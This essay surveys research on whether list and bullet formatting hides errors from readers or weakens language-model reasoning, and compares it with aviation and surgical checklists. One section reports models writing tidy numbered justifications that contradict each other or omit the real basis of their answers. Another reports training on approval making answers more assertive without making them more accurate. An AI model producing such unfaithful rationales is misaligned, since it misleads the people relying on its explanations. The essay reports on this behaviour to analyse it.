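A reader may fail to report an error because they never noticed it. But they may also have had a doubt and let it pass, perhaps because the answer looked like the work of someone who had checked it. Psychologists separate these two possibilities with a measure called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

Hits are the share of flawed answers in which the reader reports an error, and false alarms are the share of sound answers in which the reader reports one. The function *z* converts a share into the number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

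The idea behind the formula is that every answer arouses some suspicion, flawed answers arouse more on average than sound ones, and a reader objects once suspicion passes a threshold. *d*′ measures the distance between the two averages. A reader who can't tell flawed answers from sound ones has a *d*′ of 0. A more trusting reader has a higher threshold, which lowers both hits and false alarms but leaves *d*′ unchanged.

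Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers of plain answers catch 70% of the errors and raise false alarms on 20% of the sound answers. Their *d*′ is 0.524 + 0.842, or about 1.37. Readers of heavily formatted answers catch 55% of the errors and raise false alarms on 10% of the sound answers, so their *d*′ is 0.126 + 1.282, or about 1.41. They report fewer errors but tell flawed answers from sound ones about as well. If their false alarm rate had also been 20%, their *d*′ would have been about 0.97, and we could conclude that the formatting had made the errors harder to see.

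Readers who don't report an error may have had doubts and let them pass, or they may have had no doubts at all. The error can do the same damage either way. Telling readers to be more critical would help those who let doubts pass, though it would also cause some extra false alarms. It would do much less for those who had no doubts. A study that counts only the errors people catch can't distinguish between the two groups.

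### Checking worked solutions

The best evidence in favor of lists comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They showed 125 American undergraduates solutions to school mathematics problems and asked which were wrong. Each student checked ten solutions, nine with a planted error, in one of four randomly assigned displays. The plain display gave the reasoning in paragraphs. The others showed it as separate steps, as lines of simple computer code, or as a diagram with lines connecting the quantities.

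| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Separate steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

All three alternatives beat the paragraphs by more than chance would explain. But they also gave each quantity its own colour, repeated the problem's key facts in a side panel and let students move through the reasoning with buttons, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from splitting up the text.

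The students' accuracy is also a poor measure of false alarms, because only one of the ten solutions each student saw was correct. Someone who called all ten wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. The alternative displays might therefore have made students more willing to call a solution wrong without making them better at spotting errors. The results for identifying the incorrect step are more convincing, since students are unlikely to find it by guessing. But Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for accuracy, step identification and time taken. It is very unlikely to be correct for all three, so the analysis needs checking.

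Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, included enough sound solutions to measure false alarms. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge under six sets of instructions. Depending on the instructions, it answered directly, worked step by step, began with a plan, divided the problem into smaller questions, applied a general template, or gave the most common result of several attempts. The researchers planted a single wrong calculation or false premise in some of the solutions, and 50 people recruited through university courses looked for the errors.

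The table shows their results, with *d*′ calculated from their counts. Picking a step or answering "I cannot determine" counted as "noticed" for a flawed solution and as a false alarm for a sound one. The "located" column covers only the flawed solutions for which participants picked a step.

| Kind of solution | Noticed | False alarms | Located | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96% | 12.5% | 60% | 2.9 |
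| Step by step | 92% | 7.7% | 95% | 2.8 |
| Several attempts | 93% | 12.5% | 73% | 2.7 |
| Plan first | 96% | 19.2% | 57% | 2.6 |
| Smaller questions | 92% | 20.8% | 90% | 2.2 |
| Template | 96% | 17.4% | 52% | 2.7 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that simple step-by-step reasoning is the easiest to check, and that the more structured kinds people prefer lead to more false alarms. Of the 50 participants, 13 chose reasoning that included a plan as the most helpful overall, more than chose any other kind. But the false-alarm rates come from very few judgments. The lowest is two out of 26 and the highest is five out of 24, a difference that could easily be chance.

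The differences in locating errors are harder to dismiss. Participants picked the right step in 21 of 22 cases with step-by-step solutions, but in only 12 of 21 when the solution began with a plan. Perhaps a plan mentions a quantity that the solution then repeats, so the same mistake seems to be in two places. Participants did almost as well with the smaller questions as with the step-by-step solutions, so more structure didn't always make errors harder to locate.

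These results don't suggest that structure made people miss errors. Participants noticed more than nine in ten errors in every format, and if structure had made them more trusting, we would expect fewer false alarms, not more. However, each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, with the error in only some of them. They may have noticed so many errors because they had seen the right number in another version. The six kinds of solution also differed in wording and length, and the website divided all of them into steps, so nobody checked an ordinary paragraph.

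### Wrong facts and missing links

The critics worry mainly about missing connections, and neither experiment provides much evidence about those. Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises. Zhou and colleagues used nine kinds of error, including missing and contradictory steps, but their overall percentages combine all nine.

Lists probably make it easier to find a wrong fact, since readers can check the items one at a time. In a paragraph, a reader following the argument might miss a wrong figure mid-sentence. Zhou's results fit this, since students found more errors when the reasoning came in separate pieces.

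A missing link between points is different because readers have no item to check. A colleague could confirm each fact on the clinic manager's slide and still miss that two of them together undermine the promised result.

We should therefore expect readers to catch more wrong facts in lists and more missing links in connected prose. These effects could cancel out in an experiment that planted equal numbers of each error, so the researcher would have to report the two kinds separately. Readers should be good at catching both kinds in a numbered argument that shows which lines its conclusion depends on, or in a diagram that draws the connections. The diagram did have the best scores in Zhou's experiment, although its lead over the steps and the code could be chance.

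Readers may overlook missing links in an argument, whatever its layout. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people judged flawed reasoning from language models and detected few of the errors of omission. The paper suggests that they may have filled the gaps themselves. Readers of a business plan may fill a gap wrongly, and prose will help only if the writer states the link.

*Critical or Compliant?* also reports that people detected fewer errors where they trusted the reasoning more (a correlation of −0.45). People lose trust in reasoning once they find a mistake in it, so this correlation could arise even if trust had no effect on how carefully they read.

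### The same falsehood in a different setting

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (2024), Anderl, Klein and colleagues kept the words nearly the same and changed where they seemed to come from. In two experiments with 1,222 people in total, participants received short general-knowledge texts as an encyclopedia page, as a chatbot's answer that appeared as if someone were typing it, or as speech from a voice assistant. Half the texts were accurate, and the others contained factual errors or contradicted themselves.

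People rated the accurate texts as more credible in every format, but the difference was largest for the encyclopedia page. It was significantly smaller for the voice assistant in both experiments, and for the chatbot only in the second. The results were much the same when the researchers removed the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, so brand names weren't responsible. A contradiction is presumably harder to catch in speech, because the listener can't go back. Parker made a similar point about slides in a talk.

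Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a clearer difference. They showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts, presented as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. One false text promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

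| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The last column, like *d*′, shows how well people told true texts from false ones. They did worse in the chat window, and worse still in the forum. If the chat window had simply made people more trusting, the ratings for the true texts should have risen too, but they hardly changed.

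Few people think of forums as polished, so tidy layout doesn't explain this result very well. The forum post had voting buttons and a username that suggested medical expertise, and either may have reassured readers. The article had a photograph and the chat did not. With only four texts, the result may also depend on something peculiar to these health claims. Still, it shows that a text's surroundings can weaken people's judgment of it, which makes it more plausible that headings and bullets could too.

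### Confidence, length and bad grammar

Tone also affects how many errors people report. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models answer in an authoritative or a cautious tone. They paid online crowdworkers to mark whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, and checked a sample of 300 answers for each kind themselves. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors, especially when the answers were assertive.

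In cautious answers, by contrast, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in answers with a normal tone, although the researchers had found fewer. This looks more like a change in people's readiness to object than in their ability to see errors. But Hosking and colleagues compare only overall error rates, which aren't enough to calculate *d*′.

Hosking and colleagues also found that a poor overall impression can lead people to report more factual errors. To check that the crowdworkers were paying attention, they sometimes paired an answer with the wrong question. The crowdworkers rightly called these answers irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the question. Presumably, a neat layout could make a good impression and lead people to report fewer errors. This would link the impression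 claim to the reading claim, but Hosking and colleagues didn't vary the layout.

Heavily formatted answers are often long, so a test of bullet points would have to keep the length the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Smyth and colleagues (2024) report that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. People also tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

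*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared how much judges mark down answers for factual errors with how much they do so for bad grammar or brevity. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to 40 general questions and edited the results by hand. Some answers were correct and well written, and others were short, misspelled, ungrammatical or false. One blatantly false answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs.

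Wu and Aji turned these judgments into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. It works like the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale: a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a tie counts as half a win. Some of the ratings were:

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct, with bad grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
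| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

On this scale, the crowdworkers would give a long correct answer a score of 59% against one with several major errors, and they would give that long false answer 58% against a short correct one. The experts would give the correct answers 83% and 69% in the same two comparisons. So when the errors were major, Wu and Aji's main finding, that false answers did better than short or ungrammatical ones, is true of the crowdworkers but not of the experts. Guadagno's football novices were also easier to impress than the experienced fans. However, a master's degree doesn't make Wu and Aji's experts knowledgeable about every question.

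The crowdworkers may not have been checking facts at all. They were asked to judge quality and weren't told to look for errors, so they may have noticed factual errors without thinking they should mark answers down for them. The two model judges, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 (both now outdated), had originally rated answers with major factual errors above answers with bad grammar. When Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 judged accuracy better, but the crowdworkers' ratings didn't significantly improve.

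Training a language model on people's approval can raise approval without making its answers more correct. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs that it can also make answers more assertive. People tended to give higher quality ratings to answers they found more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on large numbers of human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. The models also differed in other ways, so the training may not have been the cause. Cohere's Command got similar ratings with less assertive answers, so developers don't need to make a model sound overconfident to get good ratings.

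## Does answering in a set layout weaken a model's reasoning?

Layout might help cause mistakes as well as hide them from readers. According to the writing claim, writing in lists lets a writer leave out reasoning. A language model may be especially prone to this because it writes an answer one piece at a time and can't erase what it has written.

### Committing too early

The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

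P(answer) = P(*x*₁) · P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · P(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) · …

Here *x*₁ is the first piece of text, *x*₂ is the second, and the vertical bar means "given". Every term also depends on the question. So each piece depends on everything before it but nothing after it.

A layout that puts the answer before the reasons can weaken a model's reasoning. Suppose someone asks a model whether a clinic should move its evening session to Thursday, and wants the answer under two headings, "Recommendation" and "Reasons". The model has to make a recommendation before it has written anything about the relevant facts, such as when the laboratory closes. If it writes "Move the session", it then writes the reasons after text that already favours the move, so it is less likely to give a reason against it. The same can happen in a paragraph that opens with the recommendation.

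On hard problems, a model often needs to write out its working before it answers. An early answer isn't necessarily wrong, since the model does a lot of computation before it writes its first word and can change course partway through. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested GPT-4o on difficult competition mathematics. It solved 56% of the problems when it could explain its steps freely, but only 17% when it had to return just an answer in JSON, a data format with named fields. Adding a field for reasoning raised the score to 59%, so the drop here evidently came from leaving out the working rather than from using JSON.

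### The first dispute was about data formats

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute by comparing free-form answers with answers in JSON and two similar formats. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in ordinary text, 75% in JSON when it could choose the fields, and 49% in JSON with specified fields.

In another task, the model had to join the last letters of several names. When a setting restricted its output to JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time, so it was explaining an answer it had already given. The restriction did less harm when the model had to choose from fixed options, and sometimes it helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, perhaps because it could no longer give an answer that wasn't on the list.

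Some of the other losses are harder to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku's score on the mathematics problems fell from 87% to 23%, but about 60% of its JSON answers contained errors that kept a program from reading them. Those errors, rather than weaker reasoning, may explain much of the drop.

Will Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the comparison was unfair. His company, .txt, works on making models produce structured output, so it had an interest in the result. He found that one of the prompts for JSON told the model "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. He wrote a clearer prompt with an example in the right format and reran three of the tasks on Llama 3. The structured answers now scored between one and four points higher than the free-form ones on all three.

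Castillo (2024) repeated Kurt's test in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, with similar results, and then tried GPT-4o-mini. The format made little difference on two tasks. On the third, tracking objects as people swapped them, the model scored 95% in free text and between 80% and 90% with three ways of producing JSON. Adding three worked examples to the prompt widened the gap, with 93% in free text and 63–70% in JSON. So Kurt was right about the flaws in the original experiment, but better prompts don't always remove the loss of accuracy.

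Neither side was arguing about bullet points. The free-form answer that Tam and colleagues use to illustrate good reasoning is itself a numbered list, which works out a week's wages in six steps.

### The format tax

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports a larger test that separated two possible causes of the loss. It defines the tax as a model's score when it answers freely minus its score when it must use a particular format. The test covered four formats: JSON, XML (which labels parts of a text with tags), LaTeX (a typesetting language for scientific papers) and Markdown. The reasoning problems were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles.

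Six of the ten models were open (anyone can download and run them), and the other four were available only through their developers' services. In the table, the "requested" column shows the change in score when the prompt specified a format, and the "forced" column shows the change when software also enforced it. Scores are averages across the three kinds of problem, with hidden reasoning switched off.

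| Model | Free answer | Requested | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (open) | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B (open) | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (open) | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B (open) | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B (open) | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (open) | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
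| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

To force a format, the software deletes, at each step, every possible next piece of text that would break the format, then scales up the probabilities of the rest. As an invented example, suppose a model reaches a field that accepts only a number. It has a 90% chance of writing "First" and starting to work the problem out, a 6% chance of writing "4" and a 4% chance of writing "7". The software deletes "First", which leaves a 60% chance of "4" and a 40% chance of "7". The answer fits the format, but the model has skipped the working.

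Just asking the six open models to use the format lowered their average score from 61.5% to 57.3%. Forcing them to follow it lowered the score only a little further, to 55.7%. The request accounted for about 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost, although researchers had concentrated on improving how the format was forced. Showing the models examples or a full description of the format didn't remove most of the loss.

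The models may have lost accuracy because they wrote out less of their reasoning. In 71% of the comparisons, the formatted answer was shorter than the free answer to the same question. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the formatted answer was much shorter or much longer than the free one. This fits the explanation, but it is only a correlation. The models also answered each question only once in each condition, with some randomness, so some correct answers would have turned wrong on a second free attempt too.

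Formatting can also make a model look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues first marked the mathematics answers with a program that looked for the right expression, and found an average loss of 10.1 points. The program was missing correct answers inside the formatting, especially in Markdown. When a model judge compared the answers instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points.

Three of the four closed models did slightly better when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano did much worse when the software forced it to use any format other than JSON, losing 59 points in mathematics with XML. It filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it mainly on JSON. They can't tell why the newer closed models mostly avoid losing accuracy, because outsiders can't inspect them.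 They also caution that open models larger than the ones they tested may behave differently.

Fan doubts that closed models are immune and thinks that most tests are too easy for them. On 133 harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% when answering freely and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on somewhat easier problems whatever the format, but a later rerun of its most elaborate JSON condition gave only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service. If so, any result for a closed model may go out of date without warning.

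### Working first, formatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of separating the reasoning from the format. In one, the open models answered freely and then rewrote their answers in the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly reduced it in two. In some cases the rewritten answers were more accurate than the free ones, by eight points for OLMo 3.1 on the science questions. So the models apparently did more than copy their answers into the format, and the improvement doesn't measure only how much the format had reduced accuracy.

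The other way was to switch on hidden reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before the visible answer. When models used hidden reasoning for both formatted and free answers, the difference between the two nearly disappeared. For each combination of open model and task, the average score with formatting was between three points lower and eight points higher than without it.

Fan got similar results by telling models to reason first and format afterwards. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hard problems when it answered freely, 37% when it reasoned inside the JSON and 57% when it reasoned first. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89%, 54% and 82% under the same conditions. But about half of Haiku's JSON answers were cut off at the length limit. With a limit four times as long, its JSON score rose from about 53% to 84%, even though it still reasoned inside the JSON. GPT-4o-mini never reached the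 limit, and raising it hardly helped.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, propose a two-step process within a single answer. The model writes freely until it produces a certain marker, and then the software starts enforcing the format. The gain from reasoning first isn't always large, though. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, gave multiple-choice questions to eight small models. On one set of questions, the models averaged 58.0% when they had to answer in a fixed format and 60.3% when they explained their reasoning first.

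Lee and colleagues had models write 500 pieces in LaTeX, and a model judge scored them 5 to 16 points lower than freely written answers. The scores stayed low when the researchers removed the LaTeX codes before judging, so the prose itself seems to have been worse. Writing freely and converting the text afterwards recovered some of the lost quality. Hidden reasoning didn't help with these writing tasks, and the gap sometimes grew when models used it. A plan evidently doesn't guarantee good writing in an awkward format.

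### From JSON to bullet points

Markdown was the tested format closest to the headings and lists of a chat assistant, but the prompt required only two headings, "Reasoning" and "Answer". The model could write bullets or paragraphs under the first. The open models lost an average of 2.9 points when asked for this layout, compared with 5.1 for JSON, though fewer than half of the answers followed the Markdown instructions.

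Models didn't always write prose when they were free to choose a format. On the logic puzzles, Nemotron 3 Nano often began with a table and filled it in before it had worked through all the clues, so one wrong entry led to others. When the prompt asked for JSON with a reasoning field, the model worked through the clues in order instead of starting with a table, and its score rose by about eight points.

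This is the most direct sign in these experiments that a visual layout can damage reasoning. However, Lee and colleagues found it by reading one model's answers to one kind of puzzle, and they didn't test the effect of forbidding tables. A bullet list of conclusions could presumably cause the same trouble if the model wrote it before reasoning.

We can therefore apply the JSON results to bulleted lists that put the conclusion before the working or cut the working to a few words. They apply much less to a list that gives the steps in order, like the wage calculation. Keeping track of JSON's brackets and quotation marks may also distract a weak model, but bullets require almost no such tracking.

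In one comparison, Fan asked for the same parts that the JSON form required, including the known values, the approach and a check of each step, but let the model write them in prose. Haiku 4.5's score fell from 89% to 81%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 62% to 54%. Sonnet 4.6's didn't change. Requiring a set of parts may therefore hurt a weaker model's performance in any layout, which is a risk for users who ask for an "overview", "key factors" and "next steps" whether or not the question needs them.

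There still seems to be no direct comparison of bulleted and prose answers to the same reasoning problems. *ListQA* (2026) tested factual answers in list form and found that reasoning first made them more accurate but could disrupt the requested layout. It doesn't establish whether paragraphs would have been better. *EffGen* (2026) compared bullets with paragraphs in the instructions given to models, not in their answers. Bulleted instructions raised a very small model's score from 52.3% to 58.1%, and a model about twenty times larger from 76.8% to 78.4%. This suggests that models, especially weak ones, follow bulleted instructions better, but it doesn't show whether they reason better when they write bullets.

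To test the claim about writing properly, researchers could have a model solve the same problems in clipped bullets, in full-sentence bullets and in paragraphs, with the same length limit for each. The problems should include facts that qualify one another, because arithmetic can be done without connecting words such as "unless". Researchers should also run the test with hidden reasoning on and off, because the layout of the visible answer may matter only when the model has to work through the problem there.

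### Neat steps that don't explain the answer

When a model reasons before it answers, the list it writes may only summarize that reasoning. The list then doesn't show how the model reached its answer, even if it is full and orderly, and a thin list doesn't mean that the model skipped the reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 leading models, and one model without the usual later training, on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, with five numbered steps explaining that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly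 answered no again, with five numbered steps claiming that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

Each list looks reasonable alone, but the model used opposite rules in the two lists. Over 200 attempts at each question, the model answered "no" 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. The stated steps don't explain this preference for "no".

Such contradictions, strictly defined, occurred in 13.5% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with hidden reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often settled on an answer and then produced reasons for it, though they can't rule out that rewording a question made a model recall different facts. The numbering didn't cause the contradictions, since a model could write the same justifications in a paragraph. But numbered steps look like a record of how the model reached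 its answer, so readers may trust them more than they should.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes newer cases, including some in which a model's written reasoning leaves out important parts of its decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research suggesting that hidden reasoning may be a more faithful account than the visible answer. If so, someone who reads only the list at the end is reading the less reliable account.

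### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's advice to use bullet points and Anthropic's advice to keep formatting to a minimum both concern the reader's convenience rather than the model's accuracy. That is sensible for a model that reasons before it answers, because it has done most of its reasoning before it chooses a format. Writing in prose may still make it state a "because" or an "unless" that a list would omit, which helps the reader check the argument. If a model does its reasoning in the visible answer, the order matters more than the choice between bullets and prose, so the instructions should ask for the reasons before the recommendation.

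## When do lists make work more reliable?

A pilot's checklist has most of the features that critics of bullet points dislike. Its items are terse, they look alike, and no "because" or "unless" connects them. This does little harm, because a checklist doesn't need to contain an argument. The crew already know why they extend the flaps before take-off, and they use the list to remember to do it.

### How small omissions add up

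Suppose a job has 19 steps and a competent team misses each one 2% of the time. If the misses are independent, the team completes every step in 0.98^19 of its jobs, or about 68%. Nearly a third of the jobs lack something, even though the team hardly ever forgets any particular step. For *n* steps, a chance *m* of missing each, and a checklist that catches a share *c* of the misses:

P(all steps done) = (1 − *m*(1 − *c*))^*n*

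A checklist that catches four in five omissions cuts the chance of missing any given step to 0.4%, and the team completes every step about 93% of the time. If the team rushes through the list and catches only one omission in five, it completes every step about 74% of the time, which is not much better than with no list.

In practice, omissions tend to cluster, because a rushed or badly organised team forgets several steps at once. As a result, more jobs are complete than the formula predicts, and the incomplete ones are missing more steps.

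### Checklists in the cockpit

The usual history of the checklist begins in October 1935, when Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, crashed on take-off in Ohio. The crew had forgotten to release a lock that held the control surfaces still while the aircraft was on the ground. Because they were experienced pilots, more training seemed unlikely to help, so Army pilots began working from written lists instead.

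In *Human factors of flight-deck checklists*, a 1990 NASA report, Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener noted that investigators often named a crew's misuse of the checklist, or failure to use it, as a cause of an accident or a contributing factor. They also looked at how pressure to keep flights moving affects the way crews use checklists. According to AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023), NASA's researchers found design faults in the lists and social reasons why pilots misused or skipped them. A pilot who has answered "set" a thousand times might, for instance, say it again without looking at the switch.

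Engineers and psychologists also disagree about how long a list should be (Flight Safety Foundation, 1991). From an engineer's point of view, a list that verifies the aircraft's configuration should include every item, while from a psychologist's it should allow for its readers' limits. A longer list covers more of the steps but may lower *c*, the share of omissions it catches, because crews get bored and hurry.

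### Catheter infections in Michigan

The best-known medical example concerns catheters in large veins, which can let bacteria into the blood. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, described an attempt to prevent these infections in intensive care. The study involved 108 units in Michigan, and Muder, in *Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections*, lists the five steps that it promoted:

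- wash your hands
- use full protective barriers while inserting the catheter
- clean the skin with chlorhexidine
- avoid the vein in the groin
- remove catheters that the patient no longer needs

*Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, a summary of the study, reports that the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months, so at least half of the units had no infections. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The summary gives this reduction as 66%, although a fall from 7.7 to 1.4 is 82%. The lower figure presumably comes from the researchers' statistical model.

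The programme also tried to change the units' culture and systems, so the five steps can't explain all of the improvement. It had no comparison group either, so infections might have fallen anyway. Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2012), in *Matching Michigan*, tried to repeat the success in England. Infection rates in the 223 English units fell significantly in the control hospitals as well as in those with the programme, according to AHRQ PSNet (2013), an American government site on patient safety. The precautions may still be useful, because English doctors may already have been adopting them. But the result shows that a before-and-after comparison can make a programme seem responsible for an improvement that was already under way. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, write that health programmes often fail to beat the existing trend, and that promising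 results often shrink when others try to repeat them.

### The surgical checklist

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item list from the World Health Organization in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team stops to go through the list aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are facts to confirm, such as the patient's identity, and others prompt the team to talk, as when the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps.

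The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Haynes and colleagues also recorded how often teams took six precautions. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the percentage drop in omissions.

| Precaution | Before | After | Omissions removed |
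|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming patient and site aloud | 54.4% | 92.3% | 83% |
| Counting sponges | 84.6% | 94.6% | 65% |
| Giving antibiotics on time | 56.1% | 82.6% | 60% |
| Using a pulse oximeter | 93.6% | 96.8% | 50% |
| Checking the airway | 64.0% | 77.2% | 37% |
| Preparing for heavy bleeding | 58.1% | 63.2% | 12% |

In the example above, only one precaution reached the four-in-five rate, and a team performs it just by reading the item aloud. The others also require somebody to do something else. The last change in the table could easily be due to chance.

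Before hospitals introduced the list, 34.2% of patients received all the precautions that applied to them. If the omissions had been independent, the figure would have been about 16%. The omissions clustered by hospital. One hospital already took all the precautions for 94% of its patients, while two others did so for none.

The hospital that started at 94% stayed there, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, which fewer omissions of these six steps can't explain. The team briefings may have helped, or people may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied. The steps themselves look more important at the hospital with the largest improvement, where the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Its teams raised the share of patients who got antibiotics on time from 30% to 96%, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

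Haynes and colleagues could not rule out that being in a study affected the results, though the results held up whether or not a researcher was in the room. They kept the study under a year to limit the effect of slower trends. The death rates are also based on few deaths, roughly 56 before and 32 after. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance.

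### What happened in Ontario

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither fall was statistically significant.

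Chance alone doesn't explain why the Ontario result differs from the earlier study's. The odds of death in Ontario fell by 9%, with a margin of error from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That range allows for a modest benefit but excludes anything like the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

One explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures in an editorial described in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the list in only 39% of operations, even though it was compulsory. The odds of death there fell sharply for patients whose teams had completed the list, but not for the others. This may be weaker evidence for thorough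 use than it seems, because teams are presumably more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are already in more danger. Urbach and colleagues think this sort of selection explains much of the difference.

Teamwork may matter more than the list. Apart from Haynes's study, the studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of lists that followed the patient from admission to discharge. Ontario required no formal team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals reported an educational programme or other special effort.

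The studies also measured complications differently. Haynes's data collectors looked for them in patients' charts, while Urbach's team relied on administrative records, which may miss some. About 61% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, so there was less harm to prevent. But Urbach and colleagues point out that hospitals are more likely to publish their results if they improve after adopting a checklist. When they wrote, no randomised trial had shown a benefit. In a reply published by Longwoods, critics objected to the Ontario study's methods, but one of them had travelled across Canada helping hospitals introduce the checklist.

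Later studies have not settled whether surgical checklists reduce deaths. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, includes a study of millions of Scottish hospital admissions in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery. Patients who didn't have surgery saw no similar improvement, so a general trend in Scottish hospitals is an unlikely explanation. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the programme. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes one of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries that found no clear relationship between checklist use and deaths within individual countries.

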